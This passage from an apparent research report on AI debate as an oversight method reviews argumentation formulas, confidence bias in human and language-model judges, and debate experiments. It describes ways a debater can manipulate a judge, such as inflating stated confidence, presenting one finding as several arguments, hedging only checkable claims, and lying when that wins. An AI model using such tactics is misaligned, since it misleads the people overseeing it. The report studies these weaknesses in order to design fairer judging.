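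Hunter and Thimm's *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) uses probability differently, to measure how strongly a person believes that an argument's premises are true and that its conclusion follows from them. A person believes an argument if they give it more than 50%. The attacks limit which combinations of beliefs are reasonable. One natural limit is that the probabilities of an argument and its attacker can't add up to more than 100%. A judge who gave 90% to b and 60% to a would have to lower at least one of them, but this limit doesn't determine which.

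The constellation approach starts with the chance that each argument is sound on its own and calculates which arguments survive the debate, while Hunter and Thimm's approach checks the judge's final beliefs. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) describes another use for constellations, representing uncertainty about which arguments a person has heard of.

### Scoring support as well as attack

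Debaters support claims as well as attacking them. Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks therefore add arrows for support and give each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before anyone responds to it. A formula then calculates its final strength. One widely used formula, DF-QuAD, first combines the strengths v₁, v₂ and so on of an argument's attackers into

A = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

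and combines its supporters into S in the same way. The final strength is

- base × (1 − (A − S)) if the attack is stronger,
- base + (1 − base) × (S − A) if the support is stronger.

For Bob's argument, the final strength of *a* is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, so the final strength of *b* is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, the same as before. The two methods always agree when the arguments form a tree, every arrow is an attack, and the arguments are independent.

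Once there are supporters, the results can be very different from probabilities. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, two supporters and three attackers, each with a strength of 0.9. DF-QuAD gives the supporters a combined strength of S = 0.99 and the attackers A = 0.999, which leaves the claim almost unchanged at 0.4955. One such supporter alone would raise the claim to 0.95, and one such attacker alone would lower it to 0.05. If these were independent pieces of evidence with those effects, two attackers would cancel the two supporters and the third would lower the claim to 0.05, so a judge who read DF-QuAD's result as a credence would be far too uncertain.

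### Arguments as evidence

Bayes' rule avoids this problem by measuring an argument's force as a likelihood ratio. Feature debate uses the same quantity, adding up the logarithms of the ratios. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford apply this idea to everyday arguments, including some that textbooks call fallacies, and argue that the strength of these arguments depends on their content.

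An example is the argument from ignorance: "Nobody has shown that the drug damages the liver, so it doesn't." Suppose the judge starts at 50%. A large safety trial would have found liver damage 90% of the time if the drug caused it, and would have raised a false alarm 5% of the time if it didn't. The trial found nothing. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5,

so the judge should be about 90% confident that the drug is safe for the liver. If researchers had tested only a few patients and had a 10% chance of finding real damage, the ratio would be 0.95/0.90, and the judge's confidence would rise only to about 51%. The argument has the same form in both cases, but its force depends on how hard people looked.

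Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, similarly show that slippery slopes and circular arguments have the same structure as arguments people widely accept. For example, a warning that one exception will lead to disaster in four steps deserves attention if each step has a 90% chance of following from the last, because the disaster is then about 66% likely. At 50% per step, it is about 6% likely. An example of a circular argument is when astronomers infer an unseen planet from a star's wobble and then explain the wobble by the planet, which is reasonable if few other things could cause the wobble.

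In their 2007 experiments, Hahn and Oaksford also tested whether people's ratings of these three kinds of argument changed with the factors that a Bayesian account predicts, and concluded that such accounts can be extended to argumentation. However, people can respond to the right factors by the wrong amount. In Farina and colleagues' experiment with coloured urns, receivers allowed for the sender's selection but were still much too confident. A judge might therefore rank arguments correctly but be poorly calibrated about the conclusion.

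The Bayesian approach can also account for a speaker's reliability, which Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional methods of evaluating arguments don't consider. Suppose Bob calls 90% of sound trials sound, but also 30% of unsound ones. His word then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a judge's probability that a trial is sound from 50% to 75%. If he calls every trial that helps his case sound, the ratio for those trials is 1 and his word shouldn't change the judge's estimate, although any evidence he shows may still count. A debater with a record of accurate statements can therefore persuade a Bayesian judge with less evidence, provided the judge knows that record.

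### Tying a forecast to its arguments

A debater might accept several objections to a claim and still give it a very high probability. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, designed a system that checks for such contradictions. A group starts with a forecast based on past data and revises it as follows:

1. Somebody proposes a new probability.
2. Participants give reasons to raise or lower it, and then arguments for and against those reasons.
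3. Each participant rates the arguments from step 2 that support or attack a reason, but can't rate the reasons directly.
4. DF-QuAD uses these ratings to calculate the strength of each reason, starting from 0.5. The participant's confidence score is the average strength of the reasons to raise the forecast minus the average strength of the reasons to lower it.
5. Each participant gives a forecast. The system blocks it if it moves in the opposite direction to the confidence score, or if the percentage change from the proposal is larger than the score allows.
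6. The group's new forecast is an average of the individual ones, with more weight for people who have better past Brier scores.

Suppose the proposed forecast for the drug is 70%. There is one reason to raise it, and Bob rates the argument supporting that reason at 0.4, so the reason has a strength of 0.7. There is also one reason to lower it, and he rates the argument attacking that reason at 0.2, so the reason has a strength of 0.4. His confidence score is 0.3, which lets him raise the forecast by up to 30% of its value, to 91%. The system would block his forecast of 95% until he lowered it, changed his ratings or added an argument.

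Bob can get around this by raising his ratings until his confidence score reaches 0.36. The check makes his figures consistent with each other, but it doesn't test whether they fit the evidence. The limit also depends on how the question is worded. If the proposal is a 5% chance that an event will happen, nobody can forecast above 10%, however good their arguments. If it is worded as a 95% chance that the event won't happen, a confidence score of −0.5 lets a participant forecast as low as 47.5%, which implies a 52.5% chance that it will.

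Irwin and colleagues tested the system on four past debates from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, with 698 forecasts from 242 users. Software inferred from users' comments how they would have rated the arguments, and gave a neutral rating to any argument a user hadn't mentioned. The rules blocked 82% of the forecasts, and the software replaced each with the nearest allowed figure. The overall Brier score improved from 0.217 to 0.204, about 6%. Irwin and colleagues report an average reduction of 33%, which doesn't follow from the scores they give. Scores improved in three debates and got worse in one, from 0.174 to 0.216.

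It isn't clear that the arguments produced the gain. Each proposal was the average of the forecasts made during that period, so the rules pulled individual forecasts towards the average, which tends to improve people's Brier scores even if nobody considers any arguments.

#### Discarding incoherent forecasts

A later system checks only the direction of a forecast. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, call a forecaster coherent if the probability is above a chosen threshold when the accepted arguments favour the event and below that threshold when they count against it. They had language models make forecasts and write arguments on 2,923 claims, then discarded the incoherent forecasts. GPT-4o-mini was right on 69% of all the claims and 80% of the 1,716 that remained. Because the filter removed 41% of the claims, the gain may come partly from skipping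 hard questions. A judge could still look more closely at cases where a forecast conflicts with its arguments.

People don't reliably notice such clashes. In another experiment, Gorur and colleagues showed participants the arguments that a fictional forecaster accepted and asked whether they agreed with the forecaster's prediction. The 46 participants who passed the attention checks gave 184 answers, and only 52% matched the coherence rule. In 76 cases, they agreed with a prediction that violated the rule.

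### Argument graphs written by language models

Language models can now write and rate arguments for a formula to combine. *MArgE* (2025) describes an early version of this approach, called ArgLLM. One model writes a tree of arguments for and against a claim and gives them base scores. A formula such as DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and the claim counts as true if its strength is at least 0.5.

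Han and colleagues compared such methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case or which side gained more audience support. Their own method, Qnt-Arg, has a model argue from each speaker's perspective. The claim's base score is the estimate from a separate "decision model", which outputs probabilities for fixed answers.

| Method | Correct predictions |
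|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers of arguments | 64.6% |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4% |
| Decision model answering directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers of arguments | 78.4% |

Adding the argument graph improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over the decision model alone. When a neutral base score of 0.5 replaced that model's estimate, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.8%. Where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33. Calculating the answer from the graph still helped somewhat, since a language model that read the same graph and gave its own answer was right 75.1% of the time.

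These questions are about who won, so a method can do well by recognising persuasive speakers. Han and colleagues also tested a second method on fact-checking. It lets more credible evidence attack less credible evidence, then applies Dung's grounded rule. On the AVeriTeC set of claims, its best accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 80.0% for a decision model that read the same ten pieces of evidence without a graph. The grounded rule accepted all the evidence in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it often didn't help the model separate strong evidence from weak.

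Results on forecasting are also mixed. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merged argument graphs from several small models released in 2023 and 2024. Giving a model news articles before it wrote its arguments often helped. For example, it raised Gemma-2's accuracy from 68% to 81% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Merging graphs helped some pairs of models but not others. On Good Judgment Open questions, Mixtral alone scored 67% and Llama-3 alone scored 78%, but averaging their ratings in a merged graph gave 68%. In all these figures, a claim counts as correct if its strength is on the right side of 0.5. A strength of 0.51 therefore counts as much as 0.99, so the figures don't measure whether the strengths are calibrated.

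A model that judges a debate without drawing a graph may weigh the arguments differently from a graph formula. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the text of debates without the arrows and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. With a simple prompt, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the formula's on short debates. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions raised this to 0.46, but even then it was 0.33 or lower on the two longest debates. The formula gave every argument the same base score, so the rankings may differ partly because the models ranked better arguments higher.

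#### Training on the graph's answer

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write and rate arguments that lead to the right verdict on a claim (true, false or uncertain). It reports better results than earlier argumentative methods on two datasets, and results competitive with models that answer directly.

The model that rates arguments is trained on the squared difference between the claim's final strength and a target of 1 for true, 0 for false or 0.5 for uncertain. This works like a Brier score for the true and false claims. But if the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 and the label is "uncertain", training pushes the strength towards 0.5. The model that writes arguments gets the full reward whenever the claim's strength is on the correct side of a cut-off, so for a true claim, a strength just above the cut-off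 gets the same reward as one near 1. A system trained this way may give the right verdicts even if its strengths can't be used as credences.

### From a credence to a verdict

Sometimes a judge has to act on a credence, for example by approving or rejecting the drug. A standard of proof is the probability that a claim must reach before the judge accepts it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the claim falls short.

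The costs of mistakes give a way to set the standard. Suppose approving a useless drug costs three units and rejecting one that works costs one. If the drug has probability p of working, approving it costs 3(1 − p) on average and rejecting it costs p. Approval is better when

p > 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%.

At Alice's 70%, the average loss is 0.9 from approving the drug and 0.7 from rejecting it, so the judge should reject it. A judge who believed Bob's 95% would approve it, raising the average loss by 0.2. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and Bob's overconfidence wouldn't change the decision. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

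The judge may also be able to wait. Suppose the loss from waiting for another trial is half a unit. Approving the drug is then best above a probability of about 83%, rejecting it is best below 50%, and waiting is best in between. Freedman and colleagues' verdict of "uncertain" also lies between two cut-offs, although their training method doesn't derive them from the losses that mistakes cause.

It is best for a judge to settle on a credence before considering the harm a wrong verdict could do. Otherwise, a judge who fears a useless drug might lower 70% to 60% for safety and then apply the 75% threshold, counting the same fear twice. Scoring the debaters only on the verdict would also encourage exaggeration, because moving the judge from 74% to 76% would change the result but moving the judge from 76% to 95% would not. Bob would gain by pushing a 70% claim just over the threshold, and Alice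 would gain nothing from being precise about a claim already well above it.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The obvious criticism of these methods is that nobody knows the numbers that go into them. Nobody has recorded how often "the researchers stopped the trial early" is a sound objection to a trial like this one. If each of the three figures in Bob's and Alice's dispute could be off by up to 10 percentage points, the chance that b stands could be anywhere from 46% to 80%.

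Even so, rough figures can show the judge what to check first. Raising the figure for b by 10 points raises the result by 7 points, while the same change to c raises it by about 5 and to a lowers it by about 5. If all three take the same time to check, the judge would therefore do best to start with b, Bob's original argument. With the costs above, a judge who rejects the drug without using numbers is still acting as if its probability were below 75%. The organisers can sometimes measure how much an objection should count, for example by looking at how often early-stopped trials reported benefits that later trials failed to find.

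Dependence between arguments is harder to handle. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) discusses two ways to drop the independence assumption. One is to trace each argument back to its supporting evidence and put the probabilities on those links. The other is to give a probability to every combination of arguments, as the estimator does in prover-estimator debate, so 12 arguments need 4,095 probabilities.

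A judge can avoid most of this work by taking the arguments in order, as in doubly-efficient debate, and asking how much each one adds to those already heard. This takes only one likelihood ratio per argument, but the judge has to know which arguments share evidence. Gorur and colleagues' graph-merging system combines arguments with similar meanings, which removes some repetition, but it wouldn't detect that two different arguments rely on the same faulty registry.

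Bob can exploit this by presenting one finding as five separate arguments. If the finding supports a probability of only 60%, a judge who treats the arguments as independent ends up at 88%, as if there were five findings of that strength. Each argument may be accurate, so Alice can't refute any of them, but she can point out that they all come from one finding. The judge could check this by asking Bob for the source of each argument.

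## Do judges reward confidence over calibration?

A judge who can't check the evidence may judge by how sure each debater sounds. That would favour Bob's 95% over Alice's 70%, whatever the trials show. Psychologists studied this habit long before AI debate existed, using fictional financial advisers and courtroom witnesses.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to an early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number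 of them, but two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. Alice and Bob are similar in that both think the drug probably works, so they will be right or wrong together.

Price and Stone attribute the preference to a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence even affected how many correct predictions the students thought the adviser had made.

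Assuming that confident people know more is often reasonable, since people tend to be surer of things they know. But this assumption gives advisers a reason to exaggerate their confidence, and Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe recent research suggesting that some do so on purpose because they expect to benefit. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think more reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow high certainty.

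### After a confident speaker is wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how learning of a witness's mistake affects that witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

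In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. After that, they believed the unsure witness more.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from similar experiments that witnesses' credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified. Listeners who react this way treat speakers somewhat as a proper score does. If the drug fails, Bob loses more credibility for saying 95% than Alice does for saying 70%. But the mistake that changed people's minds about the car accident was unrelated to it, so a debater might gain by catching an opponent in a confident error on a trivial point. Listeners also can't punish errors they never hear about. A debater therefore does best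 by hedging the claims a judge can check and sounding certain about the rest.

### When checking costs something

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After a first estimate, each participant got advice from a fictional adviser, who named a ten-pound range and gave a percentage confidence in it. Confident advisers averaged about 95% and unsure ones about 30%. Half of each kind always named the right range, and the other half always named a wrong one.

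One group of participants learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, a second group never did, and a third could buy this feedback for one lottery ticket. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on the adviser | Persuasion by a confident adviser | Persuasion by an unsure adviser |
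|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, accuracy mattered, and the gap between confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Participants moved 82% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 53% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones. They rated confident but inaccurate advisers the least credible. Without feedback, confidence mattered a great deal and accuracy made no difference.

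Advisers' confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of the participants with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. In a debate, Bob's certainty could raise the judge's credence and keep the judge from examining the trial that would lower it.

The payment formula printed in the paper may have made everyone's estimates more extreme. It isn't a proper scoring rule, which means participants could expect to earn more by misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believed one range had a 70% chance and another had 30% could expect 0.95 tickets for reporting this honestly and 1.1 for claiming 100% for the likelier range. The formula was the same for every group, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

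### AI judges and hedging words

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether language models judge the same answer differently when it is worded with more or less certainty. It used 2,000 answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), and people checked the results and made them sound natural. Five models then judged the plain, confident and hedged versions against a reference answer. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

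| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Most of the judges preferred plain statements to boastful ones, but hedging did the most harm. Tone hardly affected nine people who did the same task on a sample of 100 answers. They correctly judged 87.3% of the plain and confident versions and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

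The size of the effect also depended on the task. When the judges had no reference answer and had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, hedging the right one cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, a smaller drop than in the table. Llama-3-70B's drop was larger than in the table, from 88.5% to 72.0%. The researchers then had Llama-3-70B compare a stronger GPT model with a weaker one on tasks where both answers, one or neither might be correct. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them.

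Marking down a hedged answer can be sensible, because speakers who say they are unsure are often less likely to be right. But here the researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were right. The large drop in the last test is a bad sign for debates about probabilities, where the judge has no reference answer and perhaps neither side is saying anything false.

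### Do newer judges do better?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find a bias toward confidence. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a larger test on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 was told to rewrite each paper in a confident version and a hedged one, leaving the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the hedged version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version for 40% of papers and the hedged version for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for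 Gemini 3.5 Flash. At the researchers' cut-off for acceptance, Sonnet accepted 21% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

Sonnet was also the reviewer whose scores agreed best with those of human reviewers. A judge can therefore look reliable on ordinary cases and still react strongly to tone.

The effect on an ordinary, careful debater would probably be smaller, because the hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. They also scored somewhat lower than the confident versions on an automatic check of faithfulness to the originals, at 0.895 out of 1 against 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters raised their score to 0.935, so the rewriting may also have softened a few claims.

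Most of the drop in scores came from hedging. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini, whereas removing words such as "clearly" had a significant effect only with Sonnet. Alice may therefore not need to boast, and could just say "the probability is 70%" instead of "I think it might be around 70%". But these experiments changed words, not numbers, so a judge might still treat a plain 70% as a sign of doubt.

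### When both debaters expect to win

Debaters can be overconfident about their own arguments as well as the claim. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models debated six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning, and its opponent normally couldn't see the bet. One of the two sides has to win, so the bets should average 50%.

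| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with bets made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, after hearing that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Bets this high on both sides would guarantee a profit for the judge in Christiano's betting scheme.

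Prasad and Nguyen couldn't establish who deserved to win each debate, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted their own verdicts. The judges also awarded about 70% of wins to the side opposing the motion. Some debaters therefore had good reason to bet above 50%, but their opponents should then have bet below it, keeping the average at 50%.

The rise from round to round is harder to defend. Each debater bet after writing its latest speech but before seeing the opponent's, so its own position may have looked stronger than it was. A well-calibrated debater would have allowed for the speech it hadn't read. When asked to think about why the opponent might win, models raised their confidence by only three points, from 67% to 70%, but they still started above 50%.

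People do this too. US college debaters in an earlier study by Meer and Van Wesep, which Prasad and Nguyen use for comparison, put their chances of winning at 65% on average. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for models facing a different model, so some students evidently expected to lose, which the models seldom did.

A model that is overconfident about winning a debate may still be able to forecast. In summer 2026, a team of AI forecasters statistically tied a team of professionals, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

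The same model could be calibrated as a forecaster and overconfident as a debater because the two tasks differ, though a team's result doesn't show this for any one model. A forecaster's probabilities have to match what happens, while a debater argues for one side and then rates its own performance. If training rewards only wins, even a model that estimates the probability correctly has an incentive to exaggerate it.

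### Do a model's hedges match its confidence?

Hedges would be informative if models used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether they do, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked each model the same question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence by the share of repeat answers that didn't contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence where the model used a given hedge, such as "I think", to get the confidence that goes with that hedge for that model. A model could pass even if it used the phrase differently from people, as long as it always used it the same way.

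Within one set of questions, these averages were typically within 8 to 16 percentage points of the model's confidence in new sentences. When the averages were applied to a different set, the typical error was 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points. The average confidence behind different hedges was also very similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of its phrases had a correlation of 0.86 between sets, but this fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A judge may learn something from whether a model hedges, but should read little into which hedge it chooses.

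This measure also doesn't track accuracy, since a model that has misread a trial may give the same wrong answer every time and still count as confident.

Judges of AI debaters could look instead at token probabilities, the chances that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared these with another model's ratings of the reasoning in debates about how to score essays. The correlation averaged 0.34 for the debater who argued for a score and 0.18 for the critic. These figures come from the best of many measures they tried, so new debates would probably give lower ones. Because the correlation was weaker for critics, a rule based on token probabilities may be less informative about them, and their job in a debate about overconfidence is to find the exaggeration.

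### What could make judges fairer?

#### Numbers in place of hedging words

Stating a probability as a number avoids arguments about what "probably" means. Words for uncertainty also vary between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found moderate or strong expressions of certainty in 96% of GPT-4o's English outputs, whereas 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak. A judge who reads translated arguments could mistake this difference in wording for a difference in evidence.

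However, people still prefer confidence when it is expressed in numbers. In Sah and colleagues' study, advisers gave percentages, and participants without feedback still followed the confident ones much more. Liu and Cohan also cite earlier work in which people judged a model's credibility better from words than from numbers. But organisers can score numbers, so a debater's reward no longer depends only on the impression it makes.

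#### Track records

The witness experiments and Sah and colleagues' results give good evidence that people stop rewarding confidence when they can see it was misplaced. But the mismatch has to be easy to see. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even though both advisers had been right equally often. Sah and colleagues suspect that comparing confidence with accuracy took more effort in that study than in the witness experiments, where the error was obvious.

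Organisers should therefore summarise the record for the judge. Suppose Bob gave each of 24 earlier drugs a 95% chance of working, and 17 of them worked. A judge who reads all 24 results may notice only that Bob is usually right. The summary "claimed 95%, right 71% of the time" shows that he is overconfident. If each drug had really had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of seven or more failures would have been about 1 in 8,000.

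The judge should see this summary without having to ask for it, because people were least likely to buy feedback on confident advisers. A record can also help Alice by showing that she says 95% about some drugs and 55% about others. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, advisers whose confidence varied between predictions seemed more expert, even when their average confidence was lower. A debater could build a good record on easy questions and then exaggerate on the one that matters, so the record should cover questions similar to that one.

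#### One tone for both sides

Organisers could have a model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain style. The 2024 study of hedging words offers indirect support, because it included pairs in which both answers were confident or both were hedged. GPT-4o chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 92.8% when both were confident and 93.1% when both were hedged. Llama-3-8B's accuracy also stayed about the same. Matching the tone removed the advantage to one side, but its verdicts still changed with the wording: hedging both answers changed 22% of them, with roughly as many new mistakes as corrections.

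A rewrite could also change the argument. For example, "This trial may not apply to older patients" states a real limit on the evidence, and removing "may not" as a hedge would make the claim false. Each debater should therefore approve the rewritten speech, and the rewrite should not change the speech's stated probability.

#### Training the judge with feedback

A little practice isn't enough to protect human judges from manipulative arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulative ways of arguing shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points, even after one practice round with feedback.

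Attempts to correct AI judges have had mixed results. Different prompts helped in the 2024 study but didn't solve the problem. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* found that three debiasing methods narrowed the average gap between confident and hedged interview answers, but some models kept their bias or became more biased.

A more direct approach would be to train the judge on debates about questions with known answers, and to score its final probability with a proper scoring rule. Organisers would randomly assign each speech a confident or hedged tone, so that tone could not help the judge predict the answer. They would have to leave the debaters' stated probabilities unchanged, because a judge who learned to ignore those would miss what Alice and Bob disagree about.

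## What have debate experiments found about accuracy, calibration and honesty?

In most debate experiments, one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and researchers measure how often the judge picks the right one. Alice and Bob don't fit this design because they would both argue that the drug works. The experiments still give indirect evidence about debates over probabilities, because many recorded the judges' confidence as well as their accuracy.

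### Stories the judge hasn't read

In the New York University experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, most of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They did so in 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Consultants who had the wrong answer misled the judge in 40% of cases. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the advantage of debate disappeared, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

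To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues grouped the judges' final answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 11 percentage points after human debates and 17 after human consultancies. Small samples inflate this measure, and there were fewer consultancies, so the real difference between the two may be smaller. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident when their confidence was below 90% and overconfident when it was above. When they ended a debate with at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time.

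*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, but language models did all the debating. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, and after debates they were underconfident. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those judgements were right. They could not report confidence above 95%, which ruled out the most extreme overconfidence and may be one reason they did better at the top of the scale than the New York judges.

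Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made debate judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Making consultants more persuasive made judges less accurate.

The debaters could show the judge quotations that a program had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Bob reports the trials accurately, so the tool wouldn't catch him, and more persuasive debaters might not help Alice.

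Researchers assigned the sides in both experiments. In at least one of the New York debates, a debater assigned the right answer still lied because lying seemed the better strategy.

### How much more does the truth pay?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy can make a useless protocol look good. Suppose an AI adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time in a simple test, so its judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would also believe a lie, so training on its verdicts would reward the model as much for lying as for honesty.

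They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The researchers run the protocol once with the agent on each side. If *p* is the judge's probability for the true answer when the agent argues for it, and *q* is the judge's probability for the false answer when the agent argues for that, the difference is

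log p − log q.

Suppose the judge finally assigns 80% to the true answer in the first run and 60% to the false answer in the second. With natural logarithms, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The judge sided with the agent in both runs and so was right in only one, but the agent earned more by telling the truth. With the adviser whom the judge always believes, *p* and *q* are both 1, so the difference is zero.

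Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report their results using a Brier version of the score, which avoids infinite values. It simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*), twice the gap between the two probabilities, and equals 0.4 in the example.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 61 points |
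| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate whichever side the agent is on, so *q* is 1 − *p*. The scores for this kind of debate imply that the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 85% on average, compared with 81% without any help. Debate therefore did much better than consultancy but only slightly better than giving the judge no help.

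This was a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that consultancy did badly because asking questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. The prompts may also have contributed, since only the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

The agent score difference doesn't measure the judge's calibration, and it can favour an overconfident judge. Suppose a judge sides with the right debater 70% of the time. If the judge always assigns 70% to the preferred answer, the average gap between *p* and *q* is 16 points. If the judge always assigns it 100%, the gap is 40 points. The log version also rises as this judge becomes more confident, but it is undefined if the judge claims certainty. Organisers who chose a protocol by this measure alone could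 choose one that leads the judge to say 95% when 70% would be accurate.

### Claims about COVID-19

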